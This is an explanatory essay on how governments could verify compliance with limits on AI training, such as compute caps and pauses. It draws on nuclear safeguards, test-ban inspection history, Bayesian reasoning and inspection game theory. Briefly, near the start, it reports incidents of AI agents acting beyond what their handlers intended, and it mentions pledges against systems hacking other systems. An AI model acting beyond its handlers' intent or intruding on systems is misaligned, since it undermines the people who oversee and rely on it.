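# Verifying compliance with AI development restrictions when detection is imperfect

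## What is to be verified, and what a clean result shows

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping a restriction that it has accepted or that a law imposes on it. Nuclear inspectors measure uranium and compare the result with the operator's books. Anti-doping laboratories analyse athletes' urine, and tax offices audit a small share of returns. All of them miss some violations. An inspector who finds nothing wrong may have visited an honest party or a dishonest one that hid its conduct well, and cannot tell which from the inspection alone. The verifier (the state, international body, regulator or auditor that does the checking) can still work out how much a clean result should change its opinion.

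The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence. Nautilus reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called in September 2026 for regulation to slow the training of new models, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted in ways their handlers had not intended. Any such slowdown needs a rule, and a verifier can check a rule only if some observable fact would count as a violation.

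### What would break a restriction

A cap on training compute is the simplest restriction to write down. Training a model means running a vast number of arithmetic operations over data to adjust the model's internal parameters. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of these operations, abbreviated FLOP, and any single run that exceeds the agreed number breaks the cap. Compute appeals to people who design verification because it relies on physical hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the amount of compute used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and that the clusters supplying it are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

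If the rule doesn't specify whether later fine-tuning, abandoned runs and the compute used to generate training data count toward the cap, a verifier and a developer can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether there was a breach. The cap can also fail to achieve its purpose even when developers comply with it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern models in use, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by about a factor of three a year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, what takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in a little over two years. Developers can also get frontier performance from a smaller model by using more compute after training, on long reasoning or repeated attempts at a question.

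A pause forbids training new frontier models for a period. A cluster of chips doing training work would break it, but the same chips also do inference (running a finished model to answer users), so a busy data centre doesn't show whether a company is complying. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use all their compute for inference and having the pause cover models that they use only internally. The verifier then looks for computing that inference does not account for.

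A developer breaks a duty to test before release if it offers the public a model that nobody has tested, or a model other than the tested one. Comparing dates and files can show whether this happened, but not whether the test was any good. The duty may also not cover a model that a company reserves for its own staff, because that model may never count as "released".

Bans on certain research are probably the hardest to check, because the prohibited work may involve only a few people, an idea and some modest experiments, with no large machine to look for. The evidence lies in code, messages and what colleagues know. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the laboratories, with broad physical access and read-only access to corporate communications and work logs. The inspectors could find research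 that power monitoring would miss, but companies would have to let a rival government's staff read their internal communications.

### Commitments in place by December 2026

Few existing commitments restrict development in any of these ways. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* reports that they also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

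CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed on 3 December to form an internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But none of the reported steps limits what a company may train, and Trump himself called the accord "morally binding".

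Legislators have used compute thresholds to trigger duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission and evaluate the model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and requires the largest of them to publish safety frameworks. Training a model above either threshold is legal, but failing to carry out the required duties is not. A verifier therefore needs a reliable figure for the size of the training run even where there is no cap.

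Companies have also held back models voluntarily. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in late September over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", in remarks carried by WBOI. The company sets the terms of such a pause and can end it.

So far, Washington and Beijing have agreed to a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, both in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November, and *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) described the channel from the White House account. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the work had begun and that he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced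 models before release, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that no content, timetable or means of applying them had been announced. Bessent added that the leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to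 keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

By early December, the dialogue had produced no published limit on AI development that a verifier could check. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

### Three proposals that depend on verification

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring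 for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Some existing models already exceed the ceiling, including DeepSeek-R1, which the paper estimates took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

To enforce the ceiling, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them, at first through inspectors with continuing physical access. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a run achieves half of that, sixteen chips would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, and about four years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban. The chip limit would therefore make banned runs very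 slow outside monitored facilities, but would do little to prevent smaller runs that should be monitored.

The draft also restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or endangers the verification methods, because better algorithms would otherwise make small runs dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI could weaken the scheme and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

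*AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, offers as a recommendation. In it the two governments strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group does not want a permanent stop. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes an arms-control deal that slows the race while research on aligning and controlling AI continues. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips would all register and submit to inspection, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Such a deal is in one respect harder to verify than a halt. Because some training stays legal, finding training does not by itself prove a violation, and the inspector has to establish which kind it was.

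The "hardwired pause" is meant to make inspection easier by changing the chips. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley, proposed that for perhaps ten years manufacturers make "inference-only" chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. Owners would register their existing training-capable chips and phase them out as replacements arrived. Until then, verifiers would check that the old chips were not being used for training.

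In the interview with Nautilus, Fithian based his case for feasibility on scale. He estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and argued that a cheat would have to hide a project of similar size. In an opinion piece for Mint, three of the proposal's authors acknowledged that a small run on a single computer may be impossible to detect, and that the pause might not last without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips.

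One doubt about this plan concerns the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium, estimates that they are one to four years away, and warns that users could probably convert some of today's inference-specialised chips to training without much effort. Future chips would have to be deliberately designed to perform badly at training.

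The other doubt is that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a run needs over time. If that number falls by a factor of three a year, the rate given in *Beyond Training*, a result that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 after five years and two after ten. The rate would probably drop during a pause, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, but nobody knows by how much. *Beyond Training* makes the length of the pause depend on this rate. Algorithmic progress is also the best argument for MIRI's research ban, though the ban would be unpleasant to enforce.

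### Reading one test

Suppose that one of these restrictions is in force and a verifier checks one developer. A false negative is a violation that the check misses, and a false positive is compliant conduct that it flags as a violation. Sensitivity is the share of violations that the check flags, and specificity is the share of compliant cases that it clears. A government wants to know how likely it is that this developer is cheating, given the result. To work that out, it needs the check's sensitivity and specificity and also a prior, which is its estimate of that probability before the check.

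Take a prior of 10%, a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general. Among 1,000 developers in this position, the check would on average sort them as follows:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In violation | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Compliant | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

The check clears 885 developers, of whom 30 are in violation, so a clean result lowers the probability of a violation from 10% to about 3.4%. It flags 115, of whom 70 are in violation, so a flag raises the probability to about 61%. The other 45 flags are false, which is a good reason to investigate a flag before acting on it.

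This is Bayes' rule. With *p* for the prior, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, the probability of a violation after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *Se*) / [*p*(1 − *Se*) + (1 − *p*)*Sp*].

A clean result multiplies the odds of a violation by (1 − *Se*)/*Sp*, here about 0.32, and an alarm multiplies them by *Se*/(1 − *Sp*), here 14.

The conclusion a government draws from a clean inspection depends heavily on its prior, the probability of a violation it assumed beforehand. A tax office can estimate a prior from prevalence, the true share of taxpayers in violation, caught or not, because it has millions of cases to learn from. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers and no history of treaty inspections among them, so the prior is a judgement, and rival governments will judge differently. After the same clean inspection, a government that started at 50% would put the probability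 of a violation at 24%, while a more trusting one that started at 10% would put it at 3.4%, and both would have updated correctly.

A second clean result from the same kind of check lowers the 3.4% figure to about 1.1%, but only if the second check's misses are independent of the first's. If the first check failed because the developer cheated in a way the method cannot detect, the second will fail too, and the verifier will learn nothing from it.

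### Declared and undeclared sites

The clearest example of a violation that a method cannot detect is one at a site the method doesn't cover. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres as separate types of violation, and they require different work. At a declared site, one that its owner has reported and opened to checks, the verifier has a list of buildings, chips and logs. It can draw a sample, recompute some of the recorded work and calculate its chance of catching a violation of a given size. Undeclared sites are not on any list, so the verifier has to search for them with satellites, sales records, informants and intelligence. How much it means to find nothing depends on how much of the world the search covered, which is itself uncertain.

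Suppose the example's 10% prior consists of a 5% chance of cheating at a declared site and a 5% chance of cheating at a hidden one, and the same check covers only the declared site. A developer who cheats at a hidden site is then as likely to pass as an honest one. After a clean result, the chance of cheating at the declared site falls to 1.6%, but the chance of cheating at a hidden site rises slightly to 5.2%, because cheating at the declared site has become less likely. The total is 6.8%, twice the earlier figure, and better inspection of the declared site cannot bring it below about 5%.

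The prospects for the two tasks therefore differ. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that with a serious effort states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, partly by installing special verification hardware there. That hardware provides information only about the data centres that have it.

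Chip records connect the two problems because they can show how many chips left the factory but are not at any declared site. Even a thorough count misses some chips. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of Plan A, gives the plan's target as tracking 98.5% of chips. If that figure is right, 150,000 of every ten million chips would be unaccounted for, more than the 100,000 that Fithian gave as the minimum for training Astra. Whether the missing chips matter depends on how many owners they are spread among and how small a training run verification has to detect.

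## Setting the detection goal

Somebody has to decide, preferably before the first inspection, how small a violation the verifier must be able to detect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their uranium and plutonium in peaceful use, has used numerical goals of this kind since the late 1970s. For each type of plant, it sets the amount of missing material that inspectors must detect, how soon they must detect it, and the required probability of detection.

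### The IAEA's method

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. In the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, this is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. The figure for low-enriched uranium is higher, at 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

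The deadline depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA makes the worst-case assumption that the state already has the necessary plants, has rehearsed the process and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. The table lists the estimated conversion times beside the detection deadlines from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary.

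| Material | Conversion time | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These deadlines apply to the sudden removal of a significant quantity. An operator could also take a little at a time, so inspectors separately check that small losses over a whole accounting period do not add up to a significant quantity.

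When the IAEA plans how many items to measure, it usually aims for a detection probability of 90%, 50% or 20%. The actual probability can be lower because of measurement errors. If an inspector has a 90% chance of picking the one falsified container, and the instrument has an 80% chance of detecting the falsification, the overall chance of detection is 72%. The agency also limits the probability of a false alarm, in which inspectors report a loss where there was none. The 2001 edition of its Safeguards Glossary puts this probability at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. The IAEA does not claim "absolute assurance" even when inspectors meet every target.

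The older inspection rules applied the same targets to every state, on the assumption that any state might have hidden facilities for finishing a weapon. The IAEA now works out the routes by which each particular state could obtain one significant quantity and focuses on the most important steps.

### What critics object to

An expert advisory group proposed the figures in 1977 only as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms, according to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005).

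Thomas Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation that had already campaigned against the significant quantities. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) called for an eightfold cut, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained only 6.1 kg of plutonium, and they argued that published knowledge would now let even a newcomer build a bomb with much less. The IAEA, which they quote, held that going well below its figures required highly sophisticated techniques available to the nuclear-weapon states.

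A smaller quantity would be expensive to enforce, as Cochran and Paine show with a hypothetical fuel plant that handles 700 kg of plutonium a year. About 15 kg a year gets stuck in the equipment, and the operators can measure that amount only to within 10%. After five years the uncertainty reaches 7.5 kg, close to one significant quantity. If the limit were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask the plant to shut down for cleaning. According to Cochran and Paine, the reasons offered for keeping the old values included budget shortfalls and plants that could not meet even the existing standard. The 2022 glossary still has those values, which seem to reflect what inspectors can afford to detect as well as how much material a bomb requires.

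Cochran argues that the one-month deadline is both too long and too short. It is too long because a state could make weapon parts from metal in an estimated 7–10 days. He finds that estimate realistic because he calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But a month is also too short for the IAEA's staff to report to its board, for the board to go to the UN Security Council and for diplomats to apply pressure.

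The IAEA also falls short of its goals in practice. Cochran notes that limited resources and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals imply. He estimates that at a large plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel, a state could remove a significant quantity in about a month without the IAEA noticing, because the loss would fall within the measurement error.

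### Three inspections or seven

American and Soviet negotiators argued over a detection goal well before the IAEA adopted one. By the early 1960s they were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests shake the ground much like small earthquakes, and seismologists could not always tell the two apart. The proposed remedy was to let foreign inspectors visit the sites of a few suspicious events each year.

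In early 1963, during talks on a nuclear test ban, Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year. The United States wanted seven, down from about twenty in 1960. In a 2026 article for the defence website War on the Rocks, the computer scientist Mark Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

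Allowing seven visits rather than three would, by itself, have done little to improve the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred Soviet earthquakes a year resembled explosions and that one further event was a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would visit the test site about 7% of the time with seven visits and 3% of the time with three. Good clues about which events to visit would have helped far more than four extra visits, and seismologists were the people to find them. They could also estimate how many earthquakes would be ambiguous and how small an explosion their instruments would detect. But they had no special knowledge of whether the Soviet Union would risk cheating, or how much a few small tests would help it.

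The argument over muffled nuclear explosions involved both a technical question and a question about how governments would behave. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues calculated that a bomb exploded inside a very large underground cavity might produce a seismic signal some 300 times weaker than the same bomb in solid rock. American scientists tried this in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966 and measured a reduction of about 70 times. This was less than the calculation allowed, but enough to make a seven-kiloton explosion look like one of a hundred tons. Supporters and opponents of a test ban disagreed about whether a government would dig such a cavity in secret and risk its reputation.

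The political scientist Nancy Gallagher wrote a history of these disputes, *The Politics of Verification* (1999). *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) places her among scholars who recognise that fear of espionage sometimes impeded negotiations but regard domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Washington lowered its demand from twenty visits to seven, which gives that view some support. Better seismology could justify a lower number, but it cannot explain why Washington would accept seven visits but not six. The president needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty, so the number also had to satisfy senators.

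Later administrations tried to define how much uncertainty was tolerable. Under Nixon and then Carter, the standard was "adequate" verification. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained in 1979 that the United States had to be able to identify cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, in time to respond. The Reagan administration considered this too lax and demanded "effective" verification. Yet its adviser Paul Nitze defined "effective" in similar terms in 1988, as detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

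The two definitions are hard to tell apart. Both include a quantity and a deadline, as the IAEA's goal does, but the quantity is vague and neither gives a probability. The main change under Reagan was in how much inspection officials thought the standard required.

### What inspections give away

More visits to the Soviet Union would also have given foreign spies more opportunities. Coe and Vaynman treat this as the general reason why states so rarely agree to limit arms. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another watches it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter the first state from cheating. But it must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. Write *τ* for the chance that monitoring detects arming, *τ*ₘᵢₙ for the lowest value that assures compliance and *τ*ₘₐₓ for the highest that the inspected state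 can safely allow. A deal that relies on inspections is then possible only if

*τ*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *τ*ₘₐₓ.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find a deal, and detection would never have to be certain. The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating rises when secret arming would succeed quickly or greatly shift the balance of power, so a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. The most monitoring a state will accept falls when the restricted activity takes place in buildings that hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

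Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because, they argue, it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone that the programmes were over, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war.

Coe and Vaynman argue, against Gallagher, that domestic politics causes trouble only because the trade-off is usually severe, so each side refuses the access that the other side's hawks would require. The outcome in 1963 fits this fairly well, since the treaty covered the tests that each side could detect from outside and omitted those that required visits. But the model leaves out false alarms, and earthquakes that looked like explosions were a large part of the difficulty in 1963. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics more weight, arguing that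 uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

In War on the Rocks, Daley applies the trade-off to AI. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. A cluster of thousands of chips is fairly easy to find because it is large and draws a lot of power. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector who checks the size of a run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing and where its bottlenecks are. Daley calls for "filterability", meaning that the inspected party should be able to confirm what the monitoring collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

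Daley's main claim is that fixing one of these problems can worsen another. Better software for analysing compliance records would catch more cheating, but it would also reveal more secrets from the same records, including records stored years earlier. If the parties share less data to prevent that, more uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents can cite that uncertainty to demand more access. Daley also assumes that both governments want early warning of each other's progress. A country that expected a lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to join.

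The AI Frontiers commentary that proposed placing inspectors inside laboratories argues that inspections need not wait for better technology. It says AI companies already log experiments and most record employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors could use those systems. It also argues that inspection would add little to the loss of secrets, because rival states can steal them anyway. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this amounts to saying that *τ*ₘₐₓ is already high.

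That is plausible for commercial secrets, but less so for computing that serves armed forces or intelligence agencies. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI and builds on its draft treaty, warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that states may refuse to open military data centres. He also describes a last resort, which is to switch off the chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the power is off. This needs no new technology and should reveal little, but the owners would lose all the income from running finished models.

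AI Frontiers also cites the precedent of American and Russian inspectors counting warheads by hand at each other's bases. But Coe and Vaynman's study of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles suggests that such a deal became possible only once the governments judged the exposure mild. Inspectors with logs and interviews could probably start checking commercial laboratories right away if both governments allowed it. The commentary describes these inspections as giving "high confidence" but provides no number, so a government could not tell whether they would meet a stated goal.

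### A draft goal for a compute cap

A detection goal for AI could take the same form as the IAEA's. With the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the goal might be for the verifier to have at least a 90% chance of detecting, in time to stop it, any prohibited training that puts 10²⁴ FLOP or more into a single model.

The quantity should apply to a model, not to a run or a building. Otherwise a developer could stay under it by training the same model in many short runs or spreading the work over several clusters, much as a nuclear operator could remove plutonium a little at a time. Under the MIRI draft, a cluster of 16 H100s is small enough to escape monitoring, and 63 such clusters hold about 1,000 chips. Barnett expects that if such distributed training becomes practical, governments will have to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or reduce their permitted size.

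The detection deadline has to fall before training ends, because a finished model is easy to copy. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models, meaning the parameters learned in training, at around one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit network link could copy in less than fifteen minutes. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and a state that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it. By contrast, inspectors who discover a plutonium theft late may still recover the plutonium.

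How much time the verifier has therefore depends on how fast the developer can train. At the rate used earlier for H100s, half of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the times are:

| Chips used | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | about 4 years |
| 100 | about 7½ months |
| 1,000 | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days |
| 100,000 | under 6 hours |

A verifier could set deadlines for detection by the size of the cluster, as the IAEA sets them by the form of the nuclear material. A yearly visit may be enough for sixteen chips. At 10,000 chips, a whole training run could begin and end between two monthly visits, so the verifier would need continuous records and an automatic way to check them.

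Cochran's objection to the IAEA's deadline applies here too, because the deadline has to allow time for the response as well as the detection. If stopping a 1,000-chip run takes nine days, the verifier has fourteen days to find it. A daily check would need about a 15% chance of detecting the run each day to give a 90% chance of finding it in that time, assuming the checks are independent. A developer stopped late in a run also keeps a snapshot of the model that contains most of the training. The quantity in the detection goal should therefore be well below the amount of compute that governments consider dangerous. Cochran and Paine recommended a similar margin for plutonium because a state could collect it from more than one plant.

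The 90% detection probability is borrowed from the IAEA's highest level and isn't based on a calculation. The goal should also reflect what would deter a developer. A 90% target is reasonable for declared data centres, but governments may have to settle for 50% or less at hidden sites. They should state that lower figure separately so that good results at declared sites do not conceal it.

The goal also needs a limit on false alarms, and for continuous monitoring this has to be a limit on the number per year. If a hundred honest sites are each tested once a year, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about one false alarm a year. With daily tests, it produces about 365. Every alarm could lead to a demand for access to a rival's data centre, so a verifier that raised that many would soon lose its access or its credibility.

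### Why the quantity goes out of date

A given bomb design needs the same amount of plutonium every year, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as algorithms improve. The threefold yearly drop cited earlier matches the low end of Barnett's range, which runs up to sixtyfold. At the high end, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²² in less than fourteen months.

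The detection deadlines shrink at the same rate. If the computing requirement falls threefold in a year, 1,000 chips can do in under eight days work that used to take them 23. A regime that kept its original quantity and inspection schedule would still meet its detection goal, but meeting it would provide less and less protection.

So the parties would have to keep lowering the quantity, and the nuclear precedent isn't encouraging. The IAEA has kept its figures despite decades of criticism, partly because smaller ones would cost more to enforce. In AI, a lower quantity would bring many small clusters and much ordinary research under inspection, and the people running them would object. A treaty could reduce the quantity automatically, say threefold each year, unless the parties agreed that progress had been slower. Any party that wanted to keep the old quantity would then have to argue for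 it. Barnett thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would also need some restrictions on research.

Compute used after the main training run is harder to fit into the goal. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, change the model's weights, so a treaty can count them toward the same total. But long reasoning and repeated attempts by a finished model add no training compute, so a developer could stay under the cap and use them to reach a capability that the cap was meant to prevent.

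A second quantity for inference could cover part of this gap. Barnett suggests that if dangerous results required a great deal of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and the verifier would already be monitoring those. The inspectors proposed in AI Frontiers would monitor how much compute a company uses to run models internally, and would judge further training by the gain in capability instead of the FLOP used. None of this would help once a dangerous model could run on a few chips, because the verifier would then have to find and monitor clusters far too small to matter for training.

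## How much detection is enough to deter

Game theorists can use inspection games to calculate whether a 90% chance of detection would deter a developer, or whether a lower chance would be enough. An inspection game is a mathematical model with two players, a verifier that cannot check everything and a party that has promised to keep a rule but may gain by breaking it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious attempts at this analysis to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms inspections. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also covers uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

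Officials and political scientists have often complained that these models treat a state as a possible cheat even after it has ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replies that the only way to show that a state does best by complying is to work out what it would get by cheating.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that a developer gains *G* from a violation that nobody detects and loses *L* from one that the verifier detects, both compared with complying. Let *p* now stand for the detection probability. On average the violation is worth

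(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

Complying is worth zero, so it pays to comply when this sum is zero or less, which means when

*p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With a gain of 4 and a loss of 6, the verifier needs a detection probability of at least 40%. Avenhaus derives the same condition in terms of the chance of missing a violation. Only the ratio of penalty to gain matters, so the condition also shows how heavy the penalty must be at a given level of detection:

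| Detection probability | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|
| 90% | one-ninth of the gain |
| 50% | equal to the gain |
| 20% | 4 times the gain |
| 5% | 19 times the gain |

The 90%, 50% and 20% rows are the IAEA's planning levels. A regime that can impose heavy penalties could deter violations with a detection probability much lower than 90%. American officials relied on a loose version of this idea in the 1970s, during the SALT talks with the Soviet Union on limiting nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists the assumption that the mere possibility of detection deterred violations among the justifications for relaxed standards in that period. That assumption holds only if the penalty is many times the gain from a violation.

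The *p* in the formula is the probability that the whole system detects a violation, so a verifier that visits half the sites, with a check that catches 70% of violations, has a *p* of 35%, which is too low in this example. Detection must also meet the threshold for every way of cheating, because a developer will choose the one with the highest expected gain. If detection is 90% likely at declared data centres but 20% likely at hidden ones, a violation at a hidden site is still worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = +2.0, so the developer will go ahead unless hiding the site costs more than 2. Anything that makes concealment slow or expensive therefore adds to deterrence, even if it never exposes a violation.

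### Why neither side settles down

The simple condition leaves out the verifier's incentive to save effort. Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If every passenger pays, inspectors are a waste of money, so the operator would want to stop the checks. Passengers would then stop paying, and checks would become profitable again. No fixed choice by either side is stable, so the equilibrium is mixed, meaning that the operator checks only some of the time and passengers pay only some of the time. Neither side can then do better by changing its behaviour alone.

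Suppose the fare is €3, the fine is €60, and checking one passenger costs €1.20. The operator checks 5% of passengers because at that rate a dodger pays €3 in fines on average, equal to the fare. About 2% of passengers dodge because at that rate each check brings in €1.20 on average, equal to its cost. The checking rate depends on what passengers stand to gain and lose, and the dodging rate depends on what checks cost the operator and bring in. For a single AI developer, it makes more sense to read the 2% as the probability the verifier should assign to the developer breaking the rules.

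In this simple game, a heavier penalty reduces inspections but leaves the rate of cheating unchanged when the verifier does not collect the fine, as under a treaty. A heavier penalty lets the verifier inspect less often, and if it does, the developer is as tempted to cheat as before.

Better instruments have a similar effect. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, analysed agreements between countries that have no third party to enforce them and found that, paradoxically, countries will use verification technology less often as it improves. For example, with the earlier break-even probability of 40%, a verifier whose inspections catch half of all violations has to inspect 80% of the time, but one whose inspections catch 80% needs to inspect only half the time. A fall in the number of inspections after an upgrade therefore doesn't by itself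 show that anyone has lost interest.

### Announcing the odds

Washington and Moscow were arguing over the number of inspections when Dresher (1962) published the first of these inspection games at RAND, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. The verifier can inspect only a fixed number of items or events, such as tremors that might be nuclear tests, and has to decide which.

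A small version of the inspection game has three periods, one inspection and a party that wants to violate once. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period, and the penalty equals the gain from an undetected violation. The inspected party can see when the verifier has used its inspection. The general solution in von Stengel (2014), *Recursive Inspection Games*, implies that the verifier should inspect in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/4 and in the third with probability 1/2. The last period gets the highest probability because an earlier inspection leaves the remaining periods unguarded. Even so, the violator can expect half the gain from an undetected violation, whether it violates immediately or waits until the inspection has taken place.

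Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, changed the rules so that the verifier could announce its odds of inspecting in advance. The verifier can move first because the other side has already promised to comply and so cannot openly threaten to cheat. To decide each time whether to inspect, the verifier can use a roulette wheel or another device whose odds both sides can check.

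Announcing the inspection odds helps because the verifier can then no longer inspect less when everyone seems honest. At the break-even odds a developer gains nothing by cheating, and the verifier can announce slightly higher odds to make cheating worse than complying. In the three-period game, suppose the verifier loses 1 if a violation goes uncaught and 0.5 if it is caught, since even a caught violation means that deterrence has failed. By von Stengel's formulas, announcing the odds cuts the verifier's expected loss from 0.8 to 0.5. The Munich operator would gain nothing from announcing its odds, because the fines it collects from fare dodgers make up for the fares it loses.

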